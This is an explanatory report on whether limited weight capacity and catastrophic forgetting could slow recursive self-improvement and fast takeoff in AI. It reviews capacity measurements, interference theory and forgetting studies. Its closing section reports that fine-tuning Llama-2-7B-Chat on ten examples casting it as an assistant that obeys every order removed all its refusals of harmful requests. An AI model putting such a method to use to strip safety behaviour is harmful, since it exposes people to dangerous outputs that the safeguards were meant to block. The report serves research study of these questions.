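# Do limited capacity and catastrophic forgetting constrain self-improving AI?

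## What is the argument that forgetting and limited capacity hold back self-improving AI?

In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. Some researchers expect this to speed up AI development dramatically. Some objections are based on how neural networks store what they learn. A network holds its knowledge in a finite number of internal values, and training it on new material often damages what it learned before. If a system must learn in order to improve, and loses something each time it learns, its improvement may run into a limit unrelated to chips, money or regulation.

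### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Its behavior depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. The facts and skills the network learns are all spread across the same weights.

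*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past human level, describes how AI models are usually trained. Pretraining is a long run on a very large body of data, mostly human-made. Fine-tuning follows in several stages with a narrower focus. These stages may use examples of instructions carried out well, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The later stages have grown and started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Developers then freeze the weights and release the model.

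Chatbots seem to remember their users, which makes it easy to overlook that their weights are frozen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a chatbot's answer doesn't change its weights, and that a chatbot that recalls last week's conversation is drawing on a separate database. The software copies the stored note into the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. The forum post *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* describes two kinds of memory with no pathway between them: lasting knowledge in the weights, and temporary knowledge in the context, which vanishes when the conversation ends. Continual learning, which means learning from a stream of new data or tasks while keeping earlier abilities, would provide that pathway.

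### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The classic account of self-improving AI comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good described a feedback process in technological development, which need not involve a single program rewriting its own code.

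Later writers often did have a single program in mind. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from more than two dozen publications, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 description of "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. Use of the term "recursive self-improvement" has since become more varied. In a 2026 note, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found agreement only that the term involves feedback from a model's capabilities to further improvements. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, while Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous development. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead requires each system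 to help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and such gains must continue along a sequence of systems.

Whether forgetting holds back self-improving AI depends partly on what counts as self-improvement. Forgetting cannot prevent mild feedback, in which AI helps speed up AI progress, because that is already happening. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a METR estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much last year as they would have in two earlier years, and that AI help with coding accounts for 80% of the acceleration. METR attached substantial uncertainty to the 80% figure, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind it. Whether forgetting can prevent runaway growth is still an open question. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), a survey of the research, finds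 systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making later ones, but no reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Self-improving AI might lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, with no need for more hardware. A related possibility is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater ability within months or less.

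### The argument, step by step

The case against a runaway loop has four premises and a conclusion.

1. To improve itself, an AI system must absorb new knowledge and skill.
2. It must absorb them in its weights.
3. The weights have a finite capacity, which is the amount of information they can store.
4. Training on new data erases old knowledge.
5. So losses offset the gains, and the loop stalls.

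The parts of this argument usually appear separately, but a reader's comment on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes close to combining them. The commenter suggests that learning within the context window may run out of some form of capacity, and adds that retraining from scratch is increasingly expensive, while repeatedly retraining the same model leads to catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier knowledge or skill caused by training on new data. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in self-training, where each round of fine-tuning on data the model has just generated can overwrite weights that earlier abilities depend on. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the loss of old capabilities among the established failures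 of self-evolving systems.

None of the premises is beyond challenge, and different evidence would defeat each.

It is not obvious that improvement requires new knowledge. Much AI progress consists of reaching the same ability with fewer resources. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's pretraining error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Such gains are recorded in code and published methods. The premise would be false if an unchanged model could substantially speed up AI research just by running faster or in more copies. It would be weaker if fine-tuning mostly brought out skills that pretraining had already left in the weights, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes as an open research question.

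A model may also be able to learn outside its weights. *When Memories Get Good*, another forum post, argues that context and stored memories can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes. Good evidence for this would be a frozen model that works for months with its own notes, acquires a skill it lacked at the start, and ends up performing as well as a model trained on that skill. Successful fact retrieval would not be enough, since nobody doubts that a model can look things up.

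A model's capacity is undeniably finite, because a finite set of numbers stored at finite precision can hold only finite information. But this alone doesn't show that capacity holds back self-improving AI. Measurements might show that models in use have plenty of spare capacity, or that the knowledge needed for better AI research takes up very little of it. In either case, or if networks could be enlarged easily, the limit would not hold back self-improvement.

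Yang and colleagues write that new data *can* overwrite important weights. The argument about erasure depends on the stronger claim that it does so whatever the training method, or that every method of preventing it takes too much computing power. A training method that added one skill after another over many rounds, without lowering scores on the old tests or using much extra computing power, would refute that claim.

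Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the losses be as large as the gains and fall on abilities that the loop uses. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research and development, from the broad ones that matter across the economy. A model that got worse at contract law while getting better at designing training runs would be less useful as a product but better at AI research. Forgetting could therefore sharply lower a model's scores on general benchmarks while the loop keeps speeding up.

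### Changing a model or building the next one

Whether the argument applies depends heavily on how the AI is improved. One way is to update the existing model's weights in place. Another is to use the model to help design and train a successor. Both approaches are widely studied. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 recent papers on self-improvement and placed 340 in a category where a model generates data or rewards that update its own weights. Another 139 concern automated AI research, where, they write, improvement "compounds across systems, not within one."

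The argument applies in full to a model that learns by changing its existing weights. Those weights must store everything new while preserving what the model learned before, and their number stays the same unless someone adds more.

A successor trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it has nothing to forget. Its developers can train it on the old and new data together, and they can make its network larger than the last one. The older model can also record its discoveries outside its weights, as code, a dataset or a paper. Genewein and colleagues count such reusable products among the main mechanisms of recursive improvement. The claims that learning must happen in the existing weights, and that new training erases what they hold, therefore apply mainly to updating an existing model. Training a successor avoids these constraints but requires another long and expensive run.

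Forgetting can still happen on this second path. A new model goes through pretraining and then several stages of fine-tuning, and any stage can damage the results of the one before. But this problem arises within the production of one model. Developers can go back to a saved copy and try again, and the damage need not build up from one generation to the next.

The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* makes a similar distinction between an "easy" form, where AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, and a "hard" form, where an AI modifies itself. The easy form amounts to training a successor. The hard form is not quite the same as updating in place, because the post requires a change beyond new values for the weights, such as a new architecture, with the system's memories and goals intact. Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from ordinary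 self-training, which is much less ambitious.

### Stopping and slowing

The conclusion that "the loop stalls" can mean two things. Let $C_t$ be a system's ability at AI research after round $t$, $g_t$ what the next round adds and $l_t$ what it erases:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t + g_t - l_t$$

The strong conclusion is that the losses $l_t$ catch up with the gains $g_t$, so ability levels off and the loop stops. The weak conclusion is that $l_t$ stays smaller than $g_t$, so the loop continues more slowly. Evidence that models forget supports the weak conclusion with little further argument, but the strong conclusion needs evidence about how the losses change over many rounds.

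Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to measure how much a slowdown matters. Their measure uses algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a given ability needs less training compute. They ask by what percentage the pace of improvement increases when efficiency rises by 1%, with human labor and hardware fixed. This percentage includes the effect of more capable AI helping with research. If it is above 1%, the growth rate keeps rising and the acceleration sustains itself. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential. Below 1%, the growth rate falls, although efficiency keeps rising. Their rough calibration puts current AI below the threshold. A one-unit gain in capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15% to reach it, and they estimate an effect of about 9%, with signs that it is increasing. The calibration does not explicitly account for forgetting.

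Suppose forgetting consumed a constant third of every round's gains. Progress at any given level of efficiency would be a third slower, but the percentage by which progress speeds up or slows down as the system improves would not change, so a loop that was accelerating would still accelerate. Forgetting could make that loop fizzle out only if the share lost grew as the system improved. Steady interference between new and old lessons would not make the share grow, but saturation could, because new information must displace old once stored information nearly fills a model's capacity.

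The time each round of self-improvement takes also limits how explosive the growth can be. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows that growth can approach infinity in finite time only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. A minimum training time for each successor would rule out that extreme, but not growth faster than exponential, which Ord treats as a separate and neglected possibility. A weak conclusion could therefore exclude the most dramatic forecasts and still allow a very rapid takeoff.

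### Who holds which view

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, see the lack of continual learning as a major bottleneck. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a model can acquire this ability by imitation. Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic consider the problem easier than it looks. Lambert expects scaling to deal with it, but predicts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that other kinds of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. *FOOM seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm* attributes the limit to the time needed to train each new model from scratch. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study the software intelligence explosion, think that automated AI research could cause such an explosion despite the need for retraining. Genewein and colleagues regard continual learning as an open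 problem that gradual additions to the present approach may solve. Their table of seven major bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence has no separate entry for forgetting or storage capacity.

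## How much can a transformer store?

Whether finite capacity limits self-improvement depends on how much a network can store and how much it needs to store for its work. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that split text into fragments called tokens and pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Experiments since 2024 put a transformer's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter.

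### How researchers measure capacity

A network with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has $2^{bP}$ possible settings, so it can store at most $bP$ bits. With 16-bit parameters, a common format, the limit is 16 bits per parameter. Some of that capacity may be unusable, because training has to reach a good setting through many small adjustments and the network must be able to turn what it stores into predictions. Only experiments can show how much of the 16 bits is usable.

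These experiments use data that the researchers generated at random, so they know exactly how much information it contains. Suppose an invented person attended one of 300 equally likely universities. Picking out the right one takes $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2 bits. A model that assigns the right university a probability of 1 after training has stored all 8.2 bits. A model that assigns it a probability of one half is one bit short. For any item $x$:

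$$\text{bits stored} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}(x)}{p_{\text{before}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability of guessing $x$ from knowledge of how the data were generated, and $p_{\text{after}}$ is the probability the trained model assigns to $x$. Adding the bits over the dataset and dividing by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter. The result is a lower bound on capacity, since the model might have stored more with better training.

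### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of fictional people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, which together contained about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They trained models on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

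When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter. None exceeded 2.3, and the number and width of the layers made little difference. Ten million biographies, names included, contain about 520 million bits, so storing them takes about 260 million parameters. After fine-tuning on questions about half the people, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half.

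Capacity in practice depended heavily on the training data. Facts that appeared only 100 times took up about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies, which covered so many other people that each one appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. With 100 appearances per useful fact, the junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20. After ten times as much training, the amount was still lower by a factor of 1.3 than without the junk. Starting each useful text with a marker, comparable to the name of a reliable website, cut the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Junk that repeated the same few facts did not reduce the amount of useful knowledge stored.

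Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The experiments also covered mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. A model with 32 experts per layer used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's, because experts that are not used for one token still store facts for others.

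### Random strings, and what happens when a model is full

To predict biographies, a model must learn the patterns of English sentences as well as the facts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed the patterns by training models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. Nothing in one string helps to predict another, so a model can beat chance only by memorizing the strings.

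The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data. The figure of 2 bits per parameter for biographies may be lower because a model trained on them must also handle many ways of phrasing the same fact.

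The same researchers repeated the experiment with real text, where a model can generalize. They distinguish memorization, or information about particular training examples, from generalization, or information about the process that produced those examples. For example, a model that gives the value of $2^{100}$ may have memorized the answer or may be able to multiply.

On small sets of text, the models memorized individual passages. Once the text exceeded their capacity, they memorized less of each passage. Their predictions of new text got worse as the amount of training data approached capacity, then improved rapidly beyond it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to general patterns. If so, a model can keep learning after it reaches capacity by replacing details with rules that cover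 many cases. That would weaken the claim that finite capacity makes improvement stall, at least where the model trains on all its data together.

### A 2026 result that seems to break the pattern

One measurement appears at first to show far greater capacity. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could perfectly memorize a given set of random facts. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They tuned training much more thoroughly than earlier studies and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a one-layer model could hold grew exponentially with its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token.

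However, this result leaves out the embedding table, which stores one row of numbers for every entity. In the largest experiment, with 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the table made up 99% of all parameters. The facts contained about 700,000 bits, but the other 4,617 parameters could hold fewer than 150,000 bits even at 32 bits each, so most of the information must have been in the table. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets, and the figure showed signs of levelling off. The models were tiny, but the result agrees with the earlier estimate for biographies.

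The experiments with structured facts are more relevant to how models learn from real data. For example, if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling, so a model that learns this rule doesn't need to store both facts. When training was well tuned, datasets with such regularities fit into smaller models than random datasets of the same size, but this advantage disappeared with the limited tuning common in earlier work.

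### What a trillion parameters can hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters stores 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, it stores 450 gigabytes. Its weights take up 2,000 gigabytes in 16-bit form.

The training data are vastly larger. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, give 7 to 20 training tokens per parameter as the range that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Developers train some small models for much longer, on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention, trained on 15 trillion tokens, falls in between. Dividing capacity by the number of tokens shows how much room there is for each one:

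| Training tokens per parameter | Room per token at 2 bits per parameter | Room per token at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 bit | 0.18 bit |
| 1,875 | 0.001 bit | 0.002 bit |
| 60,000 | 0.00003 bit | 0.00006 bit |

A tiny fraction of a bit per token may be enough, because a model doesn't need to store its training text. Much of that text repeats the same facts in different words, and much of the rest follows from rules. For instance, there are a million addition problems with two whole numbers below 1,000, but the method of adding digits and carrying takes a few lines to describe.

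Some content is not worth storing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in data into structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract and a remainder that it cannot predict. A file of randomly generated passwords contains plenty of information in the usual sense but almost nothing to learn. A model can remain uncertain about such material without becoming less capable.

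Structure takes up space too, and it can come from computation as well as from new data. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. The games have short rules and the program used no human examples, yet the trained network is large. A player with unlimited time could work out the best move from the rules alone, but a player with limited time benefits from storing patterns it would otherwise have to rediscover. A self-improving system might therefore fill its weights with its own discoveries, even without new facts from outside.

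How quickly this would happen depends on how much information those discoveries contain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A trillion-parameter model storing 2 bits per parameter could hold more than 140 times that amount, or some 40 billion of their invented biographies. Less of that space would be free in practice, because the same weights must also hold language and skills, and rarely repeated facts are stored less efficiently. Still, new findings about AI research would have to contain a very large amount of information to fill such a model. The problem is more serious for small models that have already trained on enormous amounts of text. Marek and colleagues found that models close to saturation could absorb new material only by overwriting old material.

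### Does memory have to grow with every new task?

All these measurements come from models trained on one fixed dataset. A model that updates its weights in place learns from new data in sequence, and theorists have studied how much memory this requires.

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) defines a continual learner as optimal if, after every task, it still meets a chosen standard on all the tasks so far. Only some settings of the weights meet the standard on any given task, so the learner must find a setting that meets it on every task so far. It carries forward its current weights and any extra information it has saved.

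If the next task rules out the learner's current setting, the learner needs information about which other settings would still work for the old tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, an optimal learner must retain enough information to reconstruct at least one example of every distinct solution that remains possible. They call this perfect memory.

They also argue that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. This claim deserves some caution. In one of their examples, the learner must find a linear model that keeps its errors below a limit. If the learner has saved all the past data, this is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently, so at least in that example the obstacle is memory.

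A later proof shows how fast the memory requirement can grow. In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022), a learner goes through $k$ tasks in order and must finish with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on each. It can draw as many examples as it likes from a task while working on it. Let $b$ be the number of bits in one example and $d$ the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the possible rules are. For some sets of rules, a learner that makes a single pass through the tasks needs memory of at least the order of

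$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}$$

Doubling the number of tasks doubles the memory needed, so the learner saves essentially no memory over training a separate model for each task. In the proof, the final task depends on the details of one earlier task. The learner can't know in advance which one, so it must keep the details of them all.

Going back over the tasks reduces the memory needed to about $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}\,d\,b$ for $c$ passes, leaving out factors that grow more slowly. For 1,000 tasks and an error rate of 1%, $k/\varepsilon$ is 100,000, so with ten passes the factor $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}$ is 10.

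These assumptions fit language models poorly. Both proofs concern worst-case guarantees, where tasks may have little in common or be chosen to be difficult. Real tasks overlap, so a model that has learned English and Python does not need to store them again for each new job. Developers also tolerate small losses on old tasks, whereas an optimal learner, as Knoblauch and colleagues define it, may not let a loss take its performance below the standard. The 2022 proof assumes that a single rule fits every task without error, which is rarely true of real text. Developers can also usually keep old data and return to it. Both papers conclude that their results favor replay, which mixes old data into training on new data.

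The theory fits best when a model learns a stream of unrelated facts in a single pass, with no access to earlier material. Linear growth is unsurprising there, since storing twice as many random facts also took about twice as many parameters in the biography experiments. A model of fixed size will therefore eventually fill up, but it may become much better at AI research first.

### Storage and computation

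Bits per parameter measure stored facts, but skills are harder to measure this way. Long division, for example, takes little space to describe but may take many steps to carry out. A network's ability to solve problems depends on how much computation it can perform as well as how much it stores.

Looped language models pass each token through the same layers several times. This adds computation without adding parameters, which helps separate the effects of the two on storage. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared small ordinary models with models that went through their layers four times. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter on invented biographies.

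The results were very different for arithmetic problems that the models had to solve without writing down intermediate steps. On the longest expressions, a three-layer network got 11% right. A network of the same size that ran its layers four times got 92%. An ordinary 12-layer network, which does about as much computation as the second network but has four times as many layers to store, got 35%.

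The same division appears on broader tests. On mathematics and reading comprehension, a looped model in *Closing the Loop* (2026) came within about a point of an ordinary model with 2.7 times as many parameters, when both used the same amount of compute to answer. The larger model remained ahead on knowledge and common sense, and it took less compute to train.

Written reasoning has a similar effect. One pass through a transformer's layers allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that text becomes part of its input, and the next pass can build on it. A problem that needs more steps can therefore be spread over hundreds or thousands of passes without changing the weights. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues showing that a looped model can simulate one step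 of written reasoning with each loop.

Extra reasoning does little to supply missing facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 30 pairs of models with and without written reasoning on questions about obscure facts. Reasoning raised scores by 2.3 percentage points on average, and the benefit vanished on the most obscure questions. Reasoning seems to help models retrieve facts they have already stored.

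An AI system can therefore get better results by reasoning for longer, without storing more in its weights. But training it to reason better means storing the improved methods somewhere. The capacity experiments do not measure how many bits a skill such as designing a good experiment takes up.

### A ceiling that rises with size

Capacity limits a model of a given size, but a larger model can store more. Li tested 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions chosen so that models could not reason their way to the answers. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The relationship is close enough to roughly estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret. By this estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has the equivalent of about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Such estimates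 can be too low for models that often decline to answer.

Newer models recalled no more of these facts than older models of the same size. Between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, Li cites a trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability on reasoning tests halves about every three and a half months. If better AI research depends mainly on skill rather than obscure facts, the capacity limit is looser than we would expect from the figures for stored facts.

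When a system needs more facts, its developers can build a larger model without making it proportionally more expensive to run. Li found that among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number active for each token, in line with the earlier experiments on biographies. Adding experts therefore increases storage with little extra computation per token, although the larger model needs more memory chips and enough training to fill the new space.

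## Why does new training erase old knowledge, and how much do language models lose?

A model with plenty of spare capacity can still lose what it knows, because ordinary training changes the weights that hold older knowledge and does nothing to protect it.

### Interference in a model with two weights

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights using only the error on the current examples. If the model's answers to other examples depend on the same weights, those answers change too.

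The smallest useful example is a model with two weights, which takes two numbers as input and produces the output

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

In task A, the model should output 2 for the input (1, 1). The weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$ solve it. In task B, the model should output 0 for the input (1, 0). The second input is zero, so only $w_1$ affects the output. Training on B lowers $w_1$ from 1 to 0 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The model now solves B, but its output on A has fallen from 2 to 1.

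This loss was avoidable, because the weights (0, 2) solve both tasks. Training on B alone could not reach them, since $w_2$ does not affect the error on B, but alternating between the tasks moves the weights toward (0, 2). Training on A again moves them from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), and training on B then moves them to (0, 1.5). This round halves the error on A, and each further round halves it again.

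A third task, C, requires the model to output 1 for the input (0, 1). Task B requires $w_1 = 0$ and task C requires $w_2 = 1$, so a model that solves both must output 1 on task A, where the target is 2. No setting of the two weights solves all three tasks, whatever the order of training. The setting with the smallest total squared error, (1/3, 4/3), misses each target by 1/3. A larger model, with a third weight that multiplies the product $x_1 x_2$, solves all three tasks with the weights (0, 1, 1).

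The loss on A after training on B is an example of interference, while the conflict among A, B and C comes from a lack of capacity. Both lower the score on an old task. Better training can fix interference, but a lack of capacity requires either more weights or accepting worse performance.

How much two tasks interfere depends on how much their inputs overlap. In this model, a training step on a new example changes the output for an old one in proportion to

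$$x_{\text{old}} \cdot x_{\text{new}}$$

which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. For A and B this gives 1, so training on one disturbs the other. For B and C it gives 0, so neither affects the other. In a deep network, the overlap that matters is between the internal representations that the network computes from its inputs, and these change during training too.

Overlap also makes neural networks useful, because training on one sentence improves the answers to similar sentences that use the same weights. A lookup table avoids interference by giving every item its own slot, but it can't generalize.

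### A problem from 1989

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wide attention in 1989. They trained a small network on sums that add one, then on sums that add two. The network abruptly lost the ability to do the first set, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. They found the same abrupt loss when they used a network to imitate a classic memory experiment on people, who forget more gradually. Roger Ratcliff soon found that networks of several types and sizes could lose even well-learned material.

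These results were awkward for researchers who hoped to use neural networks as models of human memory, because people learn most things in sequence. One explanation for the difference is that the brain has two memory systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, as Transformer explains, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually. Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), an essay on how the field has changed, describes the hippocampus holding a new memory while the cortex slowly learns it, mixed in with other experiences. This process resembles alternating between tasks A and B, and inspired the use of replay in machine learning.

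Researchers also noticed early on that previous training could reduce forgetting. At a workshop summarized in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, Hetherington presented a technique that first trained a network on many items similar to those it would later learn in sequence. Modern language models get something like this from pretraining, and Lampinen argues that pretraining and model size have greatly reduced interference. In image-recognition experiments, wider networks forget less, partly because the weight changes for different tasks overlap less. Developers also train language models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

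That last point shows that developers can manage interference by choosing the data, testing the result and adjusting the process. It doesn't show how much a model loses when someone trains it on something new without these precautions.

### How much do language models lose?

In an early study, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found heavy losses. They trained models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. The training made three passes over 100,000 examples and included no data from earlier tasks. After each task, they tested the models on general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

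The largest BLOOMZ model, with 7.1 billion parameters, lost 18% of its original score on knowledge, 14% on reasoning and 27% on reading comprehension, averaged over the five stages. LLaMA-7B lost 31% to 35% in all three areas. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already trained to follow a wide range of instructions, lost 18% on knowledge and only 8% to 10% in the other two areas. Undesirable behaviors also weakened. For example, the largest BLOOMZ model became less likely to prefer sentences that repeat stereotypes about physical appearance.

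Larger BLOOMZ models appeared to forget more, but the raw scores on the knowledge test suggest a different reading:

| BLOOMZ parameters | Score before | Score after all five tasks | Average relative loss over the five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

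The questions had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. All four models ended up close to that level. Luo, Yang and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more points because they started with higher scores. We therefore can't tell from this test whether larger models are more fragile, because even the smallest model lost nearly everything the test could measure.

Average scores can also hide forgetting, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others keeps the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore tracked individual questions in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, then subtracted the changes expected from chance. Without this correction, a model that guesses on four-option questions before and after training would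 appear to forget about 19% of them.

Researchers compared nearly 30 models, before and after training, on 12 benchmarks. Most were products of real development work, such as versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialized for coding or mathematics and versions of Llama trained to follow instructions. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. After instruction tuning, models forgot the most about culture and general facts, but their mathematics scores improved. Base models trained to reason improved greatly in mathematics and logic and forgot little outside culture and general facts. Larger models usually forgot less, though there was no clear pattern when developers trained instruction-tuned models on large amounts of reasoning data.

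Harmon and colleagues point out that their results differ from the continual-learning literature, which mostly reports severe forgetting. Developers choose training data to produce a good model and release the models that turn out well, whereas a researcher who trains a model on five narrow tasks in a row is looking for forgetting.

*CapTrack* (2026), by Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, provides the broadest measurements. The researchers took seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, and trained them further on legal or medical material. Their methods included instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favor the better of two answers. They then measured how much each model's results on 28 benchmarks had changed.

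Instruction fine-tuning lowered results by 12.7% on average, even though half of its 60,000 examples were general rather than legal or medical. DPO lowered them by about 2.5%. The gap between the two methods remained when the researchers matched the training conditions, so the choice of data doesn't explain most of it.

These averages cover more than knowledge. Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift as forgetting, including shorter answers and plainer formatting, which were among the largest changes. Gemma's answers became 39% less verbose, which some users might welcome. Other losses were more clearly harmful. After legal training with instruction fine-tuning, Llama's results in languages other than English fell by up to 29%. Its scores also fell by 8% for reasoning, 7% for using software tools, and 17% for keeping track of a conversation over several turns. An AI system that does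 research needs the last three abilities, so forgetting can affect skills that a self-improvement loop depends on.

Standard tests can miss such losses. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher than before on tests of knowledge and instruction following, but its multilingual performance fell by 16%.

Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's number of parameters and how much it forgot. The model family mattered more. Qwen's knowledge and reasoning stayed mostly stable under training that noticeably damaged Llama and Gemma. This casts doubt on the expectation that scaling alone will remove interference, although the experiments did not compare the same model at many sizes under identical pretraining.

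Narrow fine-tuning can still severely damage recent models. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on example answers lowered scores for general capabilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on nutrition reduced the share of non-food queries it acknowledged from 99.6% to 10.7%.

### Safety behavior can disappear after ten examples

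In the later stages of training, developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can erase this behavior too. Researchers found that fine-tuning on ten examples could destroy it. The examples gave the model a new identity as an assistant that obeys every order.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model initially refused every harmful request in a standard test, but after ten passes through the ten examples, it refused none.

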